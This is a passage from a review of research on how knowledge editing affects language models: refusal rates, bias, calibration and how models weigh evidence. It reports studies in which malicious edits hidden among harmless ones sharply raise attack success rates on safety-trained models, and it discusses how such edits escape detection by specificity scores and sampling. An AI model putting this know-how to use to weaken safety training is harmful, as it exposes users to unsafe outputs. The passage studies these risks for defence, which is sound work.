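No rise reaches two standard errors. The largest is 2.4 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, for AlphaEdit on Qwen3-4B with ZsRE. All six Llama figures lie above the unedited one, but this may not be a pattern because they share one baseline. If the unedited Llama happened to do slightly better than usual on these questions, all six rises would be overstated.

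The harmfulness scores also changed little after the CounterFact edits. The unedited Llama averaged 1.68, and its three edited versions averaged between 1.65 and 1.68. The unedited Qwen3-4B averaged 1.38, as did its NSE and MEMIT versions. AlphaEdit raised Qwen's score to 1.48, a difference too small to mean much.

The 14-billion-parameter model had rates of 11.7% to 13.0% after editing, but without a figure for the unedited model, we can't tell whether editing raised them, lowered them or left them unchanged. NSE also failed to write most of its facts into this model, with an efficacy of 41.5%, so its result reflects attempted edits more than successful ones. MEMIT and AlphaEdit wrote all of their facts, and neither method's rate stands out.

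These experiments therefore give no evidence that a few hundred harmless edits measurably reduce refusals. That is some reassurance for operators who edit on a small scale, although 700 questions are too few to detect a drop of one or two points.

### The dip at 2,500 edits, and models that are breaking down

The attack success rate on Llama edited with AlphaEdit fell from 21.0% to 17.9% between 2,000 and 2,500 edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that a decline in the model's general ability may have caused this, in which case the model had not become safer.

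This is possible, but the published figures do little to support it. The fall is 22 answers, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The detailed results for these long series don't include a test of general ability at 2,000 or 2,500 edits. The measures they do include barely changed, with efficacy staying at 99.0%, generalization going from 86.9% to 87.3%, and specificity from 60.6% to 62.3%. On Qwen, the rate with AlphaEdit also dipped at 2,500 edits, from 14.0% to 12.6%, and then rose to 15.6% at 3,000. Lost ability would not easily explain that dip, because the rate recovered while the editing continued.

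Other work makes an eventual decline plausible. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports a test of 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit preserved general ability competitively in the early stages but lost more of it after many edits. It is unknown whether this loss begins around the 2,500th edit in the setup used by Wang and colleagues. Counting refusals, unsafe answers and unusable output at 2,000 and 2,500 edits would have tested their explanation directly.

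Loss of general ability is a more serious problem for the AlphaEdit results on Qwen. After only 1,000 CounterFact edits, that model scored 0.47 on MMLU, while the NSE version scored 0.61 and the MEMIT version 0.64. It was also far behind on tests of grammatical judgement (0.49, against 0.70 and 0.78) and of whether one sentence follows from another (0.43, against 0.61 and 0.66). By 3,500 edits it had collapsed, and Wang and colleagues did not report an attack success rate. Yet its editing scores were almost the same as at 3,000 edits, with efficacy unchanged at 86.5% and specificity down from 59.8% to 59.3%. These scores compare two probabilities, and evidently they can stay steady even when a model stops producing usable text. They therefore don't guarantee that the model was working properly at 3,000 edits, when 15.6% of its answers counted as unsafe.

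Damage of this kind could push the measured rate up as well as down, because classifiers sometimes mark gibberish as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it often replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these replies as unsafe. Its harmfulness ratings rose as the model's output became less coherent, and the researchers concluded that the ratings reflected a lack of capability rather than a lack of safety. Wang and colleagues used a different classifier, which may not share this fault. Still, the rise with AlphaEdit on Qwen is the result that most needs checking by human readers, even though sampling error alone does not explain it.

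The NSE result on Qwen is easier to trust because the model's MMLU score was reasonable after 1,000 edits. But the editor's efficacy then fell from 99.0% to 87.8% by 3,500 edits.

### Ranking the three editors

MEMIT did the least damage to refusals, most clearly on Qwen. After 3,500 edits, the attack success rate was 10.7% with MEMIT and 17.4% with NSE, a difference of 3.6 standard errors. MEMIT also edited more of the facts successfully, with an efficacy of 97.4% against 87.8%, so less effective editing does not explain its better safety result.

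AlphaEdit did the most damage on Llama, at least up to 2,000 edits. Its rate at 2,000 edits was 21.0%, about four standard errors above those of NSE (13.0%) and MEMIT (13.3%). This is surprising because AlphaEdit has the strictest protection for old facts. At 2,500 edits AlphaEdit still had the highest rate, but NSE had overtaken MEMIT and the gaps had narrowed. AlphaEdit was three points above MEMIT, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors, so the editors could not be ranked with any confidence from the results at 2,500 edits alone.

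AlphaEdit and NSE do not rank in a consistent order. On Qwen they were 2.2 points apart at 3,000 edits, a difference that could be due to chance, and they can't be compared at 3,500 because AlphaEdit had collapsed. On Llama, NSE's one jump came at the last measurement, so it might have kept rising with more edits. A ranking at a fixed number of edits partly depends on when each editor starts to do harm.

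The ranking may also depend on the questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics made it safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another, with the same classifier judging both. Wang and colleagues used only one set of questions for the long series of edits, and the ranking has not been tested on another.

### No replication, and no long test with true facts

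No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments. The closest study, by Li and colleagues, stopped at 1,000 edits in its safety tests and used multiple-choice benchmarks instead of harmful requests. No one seems to have made more than 1,000 harmless edits to a safety-trained model larger than Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then scored its answers to harmful questions. The evidence for a rise comes from one research group and two fairly small models.

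It also rests on invented facts. An operator keeping a model up to date would insert true ones, and nobody appears to have measured refusals over a long series of true edits. The ZsRE runs come closest, but they ended at 1,000 edits, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the inserted answers were true.

Some evidence suggests that falsehood could matter. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmless statements about 12 recent events, one event at a time. For each event, they prepared matched training sets that differed in whether the central claim was true. Models trained on the true version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions no more often than the base rate. Models trained to assert the false version gave misaligned answers more often, and the increase was larger the more strongly the model's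 internal activations still favoured the true fact (a correlation of 0.96 across the events on one set of questions). CounterFact's targets are statements to which the model assigns low probability, so its edits might have a similar effect.

The comparison is loose. Fine-tuning changes a model differently from locate-then-edit methods, and the questions tested for misaligned answers in general, not refusals of harmful requests. If the result did carry over, tests with CounterFact would exaggerate the danger of edits that state something a model has already partly learned, but they might not exaggerate the danger of real updates. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose events for which the model already favored the true outcome, so their true statements did not contradict what it had learned. The name of a new prime minister does contradict what an older model has learned, and they point out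 that, to the model, such an update is indistinguishable from a false fact.

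## How the subject matter of the edits changes the damage

In the long CounterFact runs, the number of edits grew while their content stayed harmless. Wang and colleagues also kept the number at 1,000 and changed the content, replacing between 5% and 50% of the harmless facts with their malicious edits. One of these edits makes the model answer "Yes" when someone asks if it is a racist. The damage from harmless edits can be judged against these results.

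### Fifty harmful edits in a thousand

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The harmless edits in these runs came from CounterFact.

| Share of malicious edits | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NSE | 13.0 | 28.7 | 37.1 | 37.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 12.4 | 25.9 | 32.6 | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 14.0 | 45.0 | 39.1 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
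| Qwen3-4B, NSE | 9.1 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | 8.7 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 9.6 | 23.6 | 45.3 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, NSE | 13.0 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 26.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MEMIT | 12.7 | 24.3 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlphaEdit | 11.7 | 20.1 | 28.9 | 29.0 | 39.9 |

On Llama, swapping 50 of the 1,000 facts for malicious instructions doubled the rate with MEMIT and NSE and tripled it with AlphaEdit. The largest rise from harmless edits alone was 8.7 points, after 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit on the same model. With that editor, the 50 malicious edits added 31 points, so on average each did more than a hundred times as much damage as a harmless one. The smallest of the three rises from malicious edits, 13.5 points with MEMIT, is about 6.5 standard errors if the test had 700 questions. A loss of general ability doesn't explain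 these results, because the models with malicious edits scored between 0.54 and 0.59 on MMLU, against 0.57 after only harmless edits.

Some of the rise may be the edits working as intended, because the malicious instructions came from BeaverTails, the test questions probably did too, and a few may appear in both sets. But 50 edited questions can account for at most 50 extra unsafe answers. Llama gave 94 more with MEMIT, 110 more with NSE and 217 more with AlphaEdit, so the damage spread to questions that nobody had edited.

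The effect of a small malicious share is less certain on Qwen3-4B. With MEMIT, a 5% share raised the rate by 2.2 points, which could be chance, and the rise was clear only at 10%. With NSE, a 5% share gave a rate of 25.7% when the harmless edits came from CounterFact and 14.7% when they came from ZsRE. Either the harmless facts made a difference or one set of 50 malicious instructions did more damage than the other. On Llama, NSE gave 28.7% with both collections.

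### The same harmful edits without the harmless ones

Wang and colleagues also edited the two smaller models with 100 malicious instructions alone. The 10% runs combined 100 malicious edits with 900 harmless ones, so comparing the two sets of results gives a rough idea of what the harmless edits added. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent.

| | 100 malicious edits alone | With 900 CounterFact edits | With 900 ZsRE edits |
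|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NSE | 33.3 | 37.1 | 36.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 34.3 | 32.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 48.6 | 39.1 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, NSE | 32.4 | 26.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MEMIT | 20.9 | 14.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 27.0 | 45.3 | 16.4 |

The rate was lower with the extra 900 edits in eight of the twelve comparisons, which suggests that the number of edits did not matter much in this range. The only large increase was with AlphaEdit on Qwen3-4B, in a model that scored just 0.49 on MMLU. The comparison is imperfect because the runs may not have used the same 100 malicious instructions, and harmless edits made after malicious ones could have partly overwritten them.

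In series of up to 1,000 edits, the content of the edits matters far more than their number. Number also matters in longer series, where harmless edits alone eventually raised the rate. Wang and colleagues did not test a small share of malicious edits in a series of several thousand. The two kinds of damage might add up there, or one might make the other worse.

### Edits that nobody has screened

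Suppose an operator automatically writes users' corrections into a model, a thousand at a time. If one correction in twenty were harmful, limiting the number of edits would give the operator little protection.

Specificity would not reveal the problem either. On Llama with MEMIT, it was 82.0% without malicious edits and 82.2% when 5% of the edits were malicious. Tests of general ability may be just as uninformative. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama3-8B after a single harmful edit with the same model after a single edit that corrected an error. With ROME, the correction lowered the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, slightly more than an edit that inserted a stereotype did. The score was 62.4% before editing, 62.0% after the stereotype edit and 59.9% after the correction.

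The operator therefore has to check the edits themselves, or test refusals after each batch. Reading a random sample helps only if harmful edits are fairly common. With 50 harmful edits in 1,000, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one. With 10 harmful edits, the sample would miss all of them about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues tested no share below 5%, so the damage from 10 such edits is unknown.

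The malicious edits are also unusually direct. A stream of user corrections would probably contain few instructions to agree with harmful requests and more false claims, prejudices and private details. The 5% results show how little harmful content can damage safety training, but they don't predict how much damage a typical unscreened stream would do.

### Harmless edits about people

Many ordinary corrections concern people, such as updating someone's career, citizenship or legal gender, or fixing a wrong birthplace. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) examined whether such edits make a model more biased, but they did not test refusals. They describe their study as the first to look specifically at editing and demographic bias.

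Halevy and colleagues' test set, Seesaw-CF, has 3,516 edits to five properties of real people: field of work, citizenship, gender, place of birth and native language. They built it from CounterFact, and as in that dataset, the new values are invented. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, which trains the model on the new fact while limiting how much the weights can change. They then used MEMIT on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

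One of their measures looks for effects on other people. Suppose an edit changes the native language of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes from Dutch to English. Barack Obama's native language really is English, and the edit should not make the model less sure of that. For Obama, the measure is

D = [P₁(English) − P₁(Dutch)] − [P₀(English) − P₀(Dutch)]

where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that the model assigns before and after the edit. A negative D means that the model has lost confidence in the correct answer, relative to the value that the edit replaced. Halevy and colleagues averaged D over people of the same race, region or gender, which they identified from Wikidata. These are some of the averages for GPT-J:

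| Edited property and method | Black | East Asian | Jewish | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Citizenship, MEND | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Citizenship, MEMIT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Place of birth, fine-tuning | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Place of birth, MEND | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.16 | −0.15 |
| Place of birth, MEMIT | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
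| Native language, fine-tuning | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Native language, MEND | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Native language, MEMIT | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The strongest sign of unequal damage comes from citizenship edits with MEND, which lowered confidence far more for East Asian and Black people than for white people. By region, the average changes were −0.28 for East Asia, −0.20 for Africa and −0.02 for North America. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the model learned more about North Americans in training, which made those facts harder to disturb.

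The pattern is less consistent than Halevy and colleagues suggest when they single out Asian and African people in their summary. Birthplace edits with MEND or fine-tuning lowered confidence about as much for white people as for Black people, and much less for East Asians, while MEMIT raised it for all four groups. On the other four models, where they used only MEMIT, most of the statistically significant falls were smaller than 0.01. Mistral's instruction-tuned version was the most affected, and D was negative for only 10 of its 30 combinations of race and property.

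D also misses one serious kind of error. Everyone in the comparison already has the new value, so a model that started giving that value to everybody would score well. This may have happened when MEND edited gender in GPT-J, since D rose by 0.89 to 0.98 for every racial group. Halevy and colleagues conclude that gender edits reduce confidence about the gender of Asian, Black and Latine people, but on GPT-J their averages by race rose for all three groups with every editor.

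### When one fact about a person changes another

Halevy and colleagues also tested whether editing one property of a person changed what the model predicted about another. Accuracy fell most for field of work. GPT-J named the correct field for 24% of people before their gender was edited, and afterwards for 17% with fine-tuning, 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. With MEMIT, gender edits cut this accuracy by 31 to 33 percentage points on base Llama-2 and both versions of Mistral, but by only 6 points on Llama-2's chat version. Citizenship and birthplace edits had similar effects on most of these models.

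Halevy and colleagues read this as evidence of strong gender and nationality bias. The accuracy figures alone can't establish that, because they don't include the model's wrong answers. If the model called physicists homemakers after an edit from male to female, that would be bias, but if it called them historians or geologists at random, the edit would only have damaged what it knew about them. Field of work is also easy to disturb, with 219 possible values in the data set, whereas gender has two and hardly changed.

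The models' descriptions give more direct evidence. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts by GPT-J, each with one text written before a MEMIT edit and one after. They scored each pair 1 if a flaw was more present after the edit, −1 if it was more present before, and 0 if there was no difference. The average for sexism was 0.51 after gender edits. After one edit from male to female, the model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". After citizenship edits, the averages were 0.17 for xenophobia, 0.08 for inserted religious content, 0.06 for racism and 0.05 for classism, all statistically significant. Edits to field of work produced no significant change.

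Most of the gender edits went from male to female, which makes the sexism score hard to interpret. The annotators' definition of sexism included negative statements about women and too much emphasis on family life in descriptions of them. Neither is likely to appear in a text about a man, so the edit may have exposed a bias GPT-J already had rather than strengthened it. Comparing the edited texts with the unedited model's descriptions of real women would distinguish the two explanations. The annotators also knew which text came from the edited model.

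Which explanation is right makes little difference to the person described. Halevy and colleagues point out that transgender women would need this kind of edit, and a model edited this way may write demeaning text about them.

### Later evidence on bias

No one appears to have published a repetition of the Seesaw-CF experiments. The closest later work is by Chen and colleagues, but they inserted stereotypes on purpose. They edited Llama3-8B with a single biased sentence, such as a claim that the poor performer in a mathematics class is female, and then asked it questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark. They counted an answer as unbiased if the model said it lacked enough information, and as biased if it picked a person or group.

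With ROME, one sentence about gender raised the share of biased answers about gender from 63.8% to 86.4%, and about race from 29.6% to 51.1%. These are averages over five sentences, and the results varied a good deal. In an extended version of the paper, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), the standard deviation for the race questions is 11.6 points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning. The rise in biased answers about race is about four standard errors with ROME and about 2.5 with fine-tuning, which is not quite enough for statistical significance with five sentences.

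The results support the idea that an edit about one group can change answers about others, but they don't necessarily mean that the model became more prejudiced. Each edit replaced "unknown" with a definite answer, so the model may have learned to stop answering "unknown". That alone would raise the bias score on every topic, even if the model chose between the two people at random. A harmless edit that replaced "unknown" with a definite answer would test this. Chen and colleagues made harmless edits for comparison but used them only in their tests of knowledge and reasoning, so their bias results neither confirm nor contradict those of Halevy and colleagues.

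### Sensitive content without bad intent

*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) found that a single accurate but sensitive edit could make a safety-trained model give more unethical answers, mostly on the topic of the edit. Such an edit is not benign under the definition used here, because the inserted text itself answers a harmful question.

Someone could still make an edit like this in good faith. For example, a poison-control service might want a model to state exact lethal doses that it would normally refuse to give. The weight change depends on the prompt and the target answer, not on the editor's reasons, so the model's other refusals could suffer as much as they would after a malicious edit. Answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give carry the best-documented risk to refusals of any content a well-meaning operator might insert.

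General claims about groups need similar care. An operator might insert a sentence about which sex does worse at mathematics, intending it only as a statistic, but it would closely resemble the sentences that Chen and colleagues used as attacks.

The evidence on changes to a person's gender or citizenship is weaker, and it concerns errors and demeaning descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a long series of such edits also weakens refusals. An operator who has to make these edits can at least read what the edited model writes about the people involved, because a specificity score would count describing someone as a cat the same as getting their birthplace wrong.

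## Confidence and the weighing of evidence after a thousand edits

Anyone who reads an edited model's answers can notice a missing refusal or a demeaning description. Other changes show up only in the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers. These changes matter in systems that act on the probabilities, such as a helpline that sends confident answers straight to customers and passes the rest to staff. Editing can also disturb how the model weighs a document against what it learned in training, which affects its answers in the many systems that give it documents from a search.

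### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it assigns answers a probability of about 80%, about 80% of them should be correct. The model is overconfident if fewer are correct and underconfident if more are.

According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure in deep learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

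ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(b) is its average confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five answers have an average confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other five have an average confidence of 0.5, and four of those are right too, so the gap is 0.3. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20.

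The ECE ignores the direction of each gap. The miscalibration score (MCS) keeps it by using conf(b) − acc(b) without the absolute value. In the example, the MCS is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.10, and the minus sign means the model is underconfident on balance.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right 75% of the time and assigns 75% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

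### Low confidence in newly written facts

*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration before and after editing in ten models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models came in five pairs, each with a base model and a version trained further on human feedback. The editing methods were ROME, MEND and IKE, the last of which puts the new fact into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

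The edits came from ZsRE and from a set of invented changes to Wikidata facts, one of which makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. Hasegawa and colleagues counted the old answer as correct before each edit and the new answer as correct after it. They measured the model's confidence by the probability of the whole answer. They left tests with multiple edits to future work, so the results apply to edits made one at a time.

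The table gives their results for ROME on rephrased Wikidata questions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | MCS before | MCS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.184 | 0.529 | 0.057 | 0.106 | −0.032 | −0.104 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | 0.216 | 0.403 | 0.107 | 0.066 | 0.104 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.250 | 0.690 | 0.127 | 0.143 | −0.123 | −0.143 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.205 | 0.642 | 0.051 | 0.089 | 0.038 | −0.086 |
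| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.125 | 0.673 | 0.038 | 0.157 | −0.031 | −0.157 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 0.164 | 0.652 | 0.044 | 0.126 | −0.016 | −0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.671 | 0.076 | 0.143 | 0.076 | −0.143 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 0.000 | 0.590 | 0.132 | 0.085 | 0.132 | −0.081 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.178 | 0.379 | 0.052 | 0.049 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.439 | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.053 | −0.005 |

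The MCS fell in all ten models, although the falls for the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral are small enough to be due to chance. The ECE rose in six models and fell in four, and with the original wording of the questions it fell in eight. The evidence that editing lowers confidence relative to accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it worsens calibration overall.

After editing, for example, the base version of Llama-3-8B answered 69% of the rephrased questions with the new fact, but its average confidence was only about 55%. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods cause this gap because an edit counts as successful once the new answer is sufficiently more probable than the alternatives. Nothing in the procedure makes the probability match the accuracy.

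Some of the shift comes from the baseline. Both Qwen models scored zero before editing, which suggests a mismatch in answer format, since models of this size can answer many such questions correctly. A model that gets every answer wrong can only be overconfident, so their MCS was almost bound to fall once they began to get answers right.

Damaged weights are not needed to explain the shift either. IKE changes no weights, yet with it the MCS on the same questions fell in nine of the ten models. A model may have low confidence in a new fact simply because it has to give an answer that its training made improbable.

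If a helpline sends out only answers above a confidence threshold, an underconfident model creates more work for staff because correct answers fall below the threshold. Overconfidence would be more dangerous because wrong answers would reach customers.

### Can recalibration repair this?

Hasegawa and colleagues did not test any repair, but they name temperature scaling as a candidate. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant below 1 raises confidence. The same constant applies to every answer, so raising confidence in edited facts also raises it in unedited facts, where the model may already be overconfident.

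They also point out that models trained on human feedback tend to be overconfident, which partly offsets the effect of editing. After editing with ROME, the feedback-trained model had an MCS closer to zero than its base model in all five pairs. This is useful when choosing a model to edit, but the two opposite errors may not be the same size.

Another approach is to set the confidence during the edit. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary editors cause miscalibration whenever a question has several plausible answers. For example, doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, and an editor that pushes one diagnosis toward certainty suppresses the others. SoftEdit, the paper's method, takes several answers with a target probability for each, such as 60%, 30% and 10%, and trains a small weight change to match them. The system stores the change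 separately and applies it only to questions similar to the edited one.

Qiu and colleagues report that SoftEdit gives better calibration than existing editors adapted to the same task, on three language models and three models that also take images. SoftEdit is designed to correct confidence around the edited question, not across the rest of the model's knowledge.

Even if an edit sets a model's confidence in a fact well, that confidence might not last through later edits. In *CaseEdit*, Reddy and Kuo (2025) used AlphaEdit to write unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws, into a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After one edit, most of the probability moved to the new answer. As they added up to 200 unrelated edits, that probability slowly declined, though not enough to undo the original edit.

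### Less stable answers after a single edit

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for damage that individual edits cause and the usual scores miss. In one example, an edit made a model say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. When asked about his teammate Steph Curry, the edited model falsely wrote that Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, but the locality score was still perfect. Gu, Zhang and colleagues write that such scores usually depend on the first token of the answer, so they miss errors later in the text.

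Their alternative is to ask the same question in six different wordings and sample five answers to each. A second model turns every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers then compute two averages:

- Aleatoric uncertainty is how far the five answers to one wording lie from their own mean.
- Epistemic uncertainty is how far the means for different wordings lie from each other.

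The total uncertainty U is the average of the two, and the reported result is its relative growth, ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues found that uncertainty grew by between 12% and 87% in every combination of editor, model and data set they tested. On Llama-3-8B, the average increase over three data sets was 35% with AlphaEdit, 45% with IKE, 49% with MEMIT and 50% with ROME. They group IKE with the methods that update parameters, but it doesn't update them, so here too an effect appeared without any change to the weights.

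To check that a larger ΔU means worse answers, they had people rate answers to 20 main questions and their neighbours on a scale from 0 to 5. The final ratings put the editing methods in the expected order, but ratings fell more with MEMIT (about 0.7 points) than with ROME (about 0.6), although ROME had the larger ΔU. The ratings before editing also varied, from 2.8 for the ROME comparison to almost 3.8 for the MEMIT one. If all three comparisons used the same model and questions, those ratings should have been about the same, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

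Some of the rewordings are very loose. One asks for the "sonic architect" behind an album, and an unstable answer to it may not indicate much. But Gu, Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling settings before and after editing, so odd wordings alone don't explain the growth. They did not add random noise to the weights for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the growth any disturbance to the weights would have caused.

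### Documents that contradict an edited fact

A passage in the prompt can also override an edited fact. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, wrote 1,000 facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then had it choose between answers. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, but only 5.9% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer. The same kind of passage lowered the unedited model's rate from 33.7% to 14.0%, so with the passage present, the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited one.

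Unedited models also weigh evidence inconsistently. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark of knowledge updates that does not itself edit models, summarises earlier work in which language models accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their memory, but often kept to their memory when they also had a passage supporting it.

These studies mainly test edited facts or facts close to them. For safety, it matters more whether the disturbance affects the rest of what a model has learned, because even a thousand edited facts are a tiny part of that. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tests this directly. It is a single-author preprint, and no one appears to have repeated its experiments.

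### Memory against a document

Anand edited 1,000 CounterFact facts and tested the model on facts about other subjects. For each test fact there are two candidate answers, the one the unedited model remembers (y_mem) and a competing one (y_alt). Given a question q and a passage c, Anand computes

M = log P(y_alt | q, c) − log P(y_mem | q, c)

M is the logarithm of the odds of the competing answer against the remembered one, so it is positive when the model gives the competing answer the higher probability. If the competing answer has a probability of 0.06 and the remembered one 0.02, the odds are 3 to 1 and M is about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, M is about −1.1.

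Every question comes with four kinds of passage. The examples below use invented wording and concern a company whose head office, according to the model's memory, is in Leeds.

| Passage | Example | Answer it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The head office is in Leeds. | Remembered |
| Genuine update | The head office moved from Leeds to Bristol this year. | Competing |
| Plain false claim | The head office is in Bristol. | Competing |
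| Unsupported authority | Experts have confirmed beyond doubt that the head office is in Bristol. | Competing |

A model that weighs evidence well should follow the update but answer from memory when given the false claim or the appeal to authority. An average over all passages could hide a failure to do this, because a model that became more willing to follow any passage would do better on updates and worse on false claims, and the two changes could cancel out.

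The agreement and the plain false claim have identical wording apart from the answer, so Anand can separate a tendency to follow passages from a tendency to favour one particular answer. To compare them, Anand reverses the sign of M where necessary so that a positive value always favours the passage, and calls the result A.

Averages of A can also mislead. In a pilot with 1,000 edits, A fell by 2.70 on average for false claims, but the median fall was 6.06, because A rose sharply for some facts. The standard deviation of A also dropped, from 12.08 to 5.56. Before editing, the model clearly followed some passages and clearly rejected others, but afterwards its decisions were much closer together.

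### Why it matters where the errors fall

A smaller spread is harmless in itself. If every value of A shrank by half, the model would make the same decisions and rank them in the same order of confidence. Harm arises when errors move up that ranking, which Anand measures with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

A researcher obtains the curve by ranking the decisions from most to least confident, using the absolute value of A as the measure of confidence. Coverage is the share of decisions that a system acts on, starting with the most confident. Risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

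Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong. The table shows the risk at each level of coverage.

| Coverage | Error on the least confident decision | Error on the most confident decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.333 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.0625 | 0.521 |

With only four decisions, the average of the four risks can be used in place of the area. Accuracy is 75% in both columns, but only the first model suits a system that acts on confident decisions and leaves the rest to a person. That system could act on the first model's three most confident decisions without a mistake, whereas the other model's most confident decision is wrong.

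Temperature scaling can't fix a bad ranking, because dividing all values of A by the same number leaves them in the same order. Anand confirms that the AURC stays the same.

### Results after 1,000 edits

The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Anand edited with MEMIT in batches of 100 facts and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) one fact at a time. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a pair of small matrices and adding their product to an existing weight matrix. One version, called gentle here, used cautious settings that Anand chose only for edit success and locality.

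The table also includes two models that received random noise instead of edits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of A, relative to unedited | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.6275 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
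| Random noise of equal size | 0.6250 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Strongest random noise | 0.3725 | 25.97 | not given | 0.088 |

(Anand also tested AlphaEdit, but the model collapsed, so its result reveals little about evidence.)

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged but raised the AURC about twenty times as much as noise of equal size did. The harm is clearer in the most confident quarter of decisions, where the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, apparently also with gentle LoRA. A system that acted on 250 such decisions would make about 86 mistakes instead of 54.

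Gentle LoRA shifted the model away from the passages, with a median change in A of −8.47, while MEMIT shifted it toward them, with a median change of +1.69. Both models became worse at separating passages they should follow from passages they should reject.

The ECE barely reflected any of this. It was 0.296 before editing, 0.299 after gentle LoRA and 0.311 after MEMIT, while noise of equal size raised it to 0.313. An operator who checked only MMLU and the ECE would have seen little reason for concern.

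An unchanged MMLU score doesn't rule out a small loss of ability, though. Every score Anand lists is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests a sample of 400 questions. The standard error of a score near 0.63 would then be about 2.4 percentage points, so MEMIT's drop of 2.25 points could be chance.

### What the controls rule out

The simplest control is to run the whole evaluation twice without editing the model. The results matched exactly, so the measuring procedure does not itself create a change.

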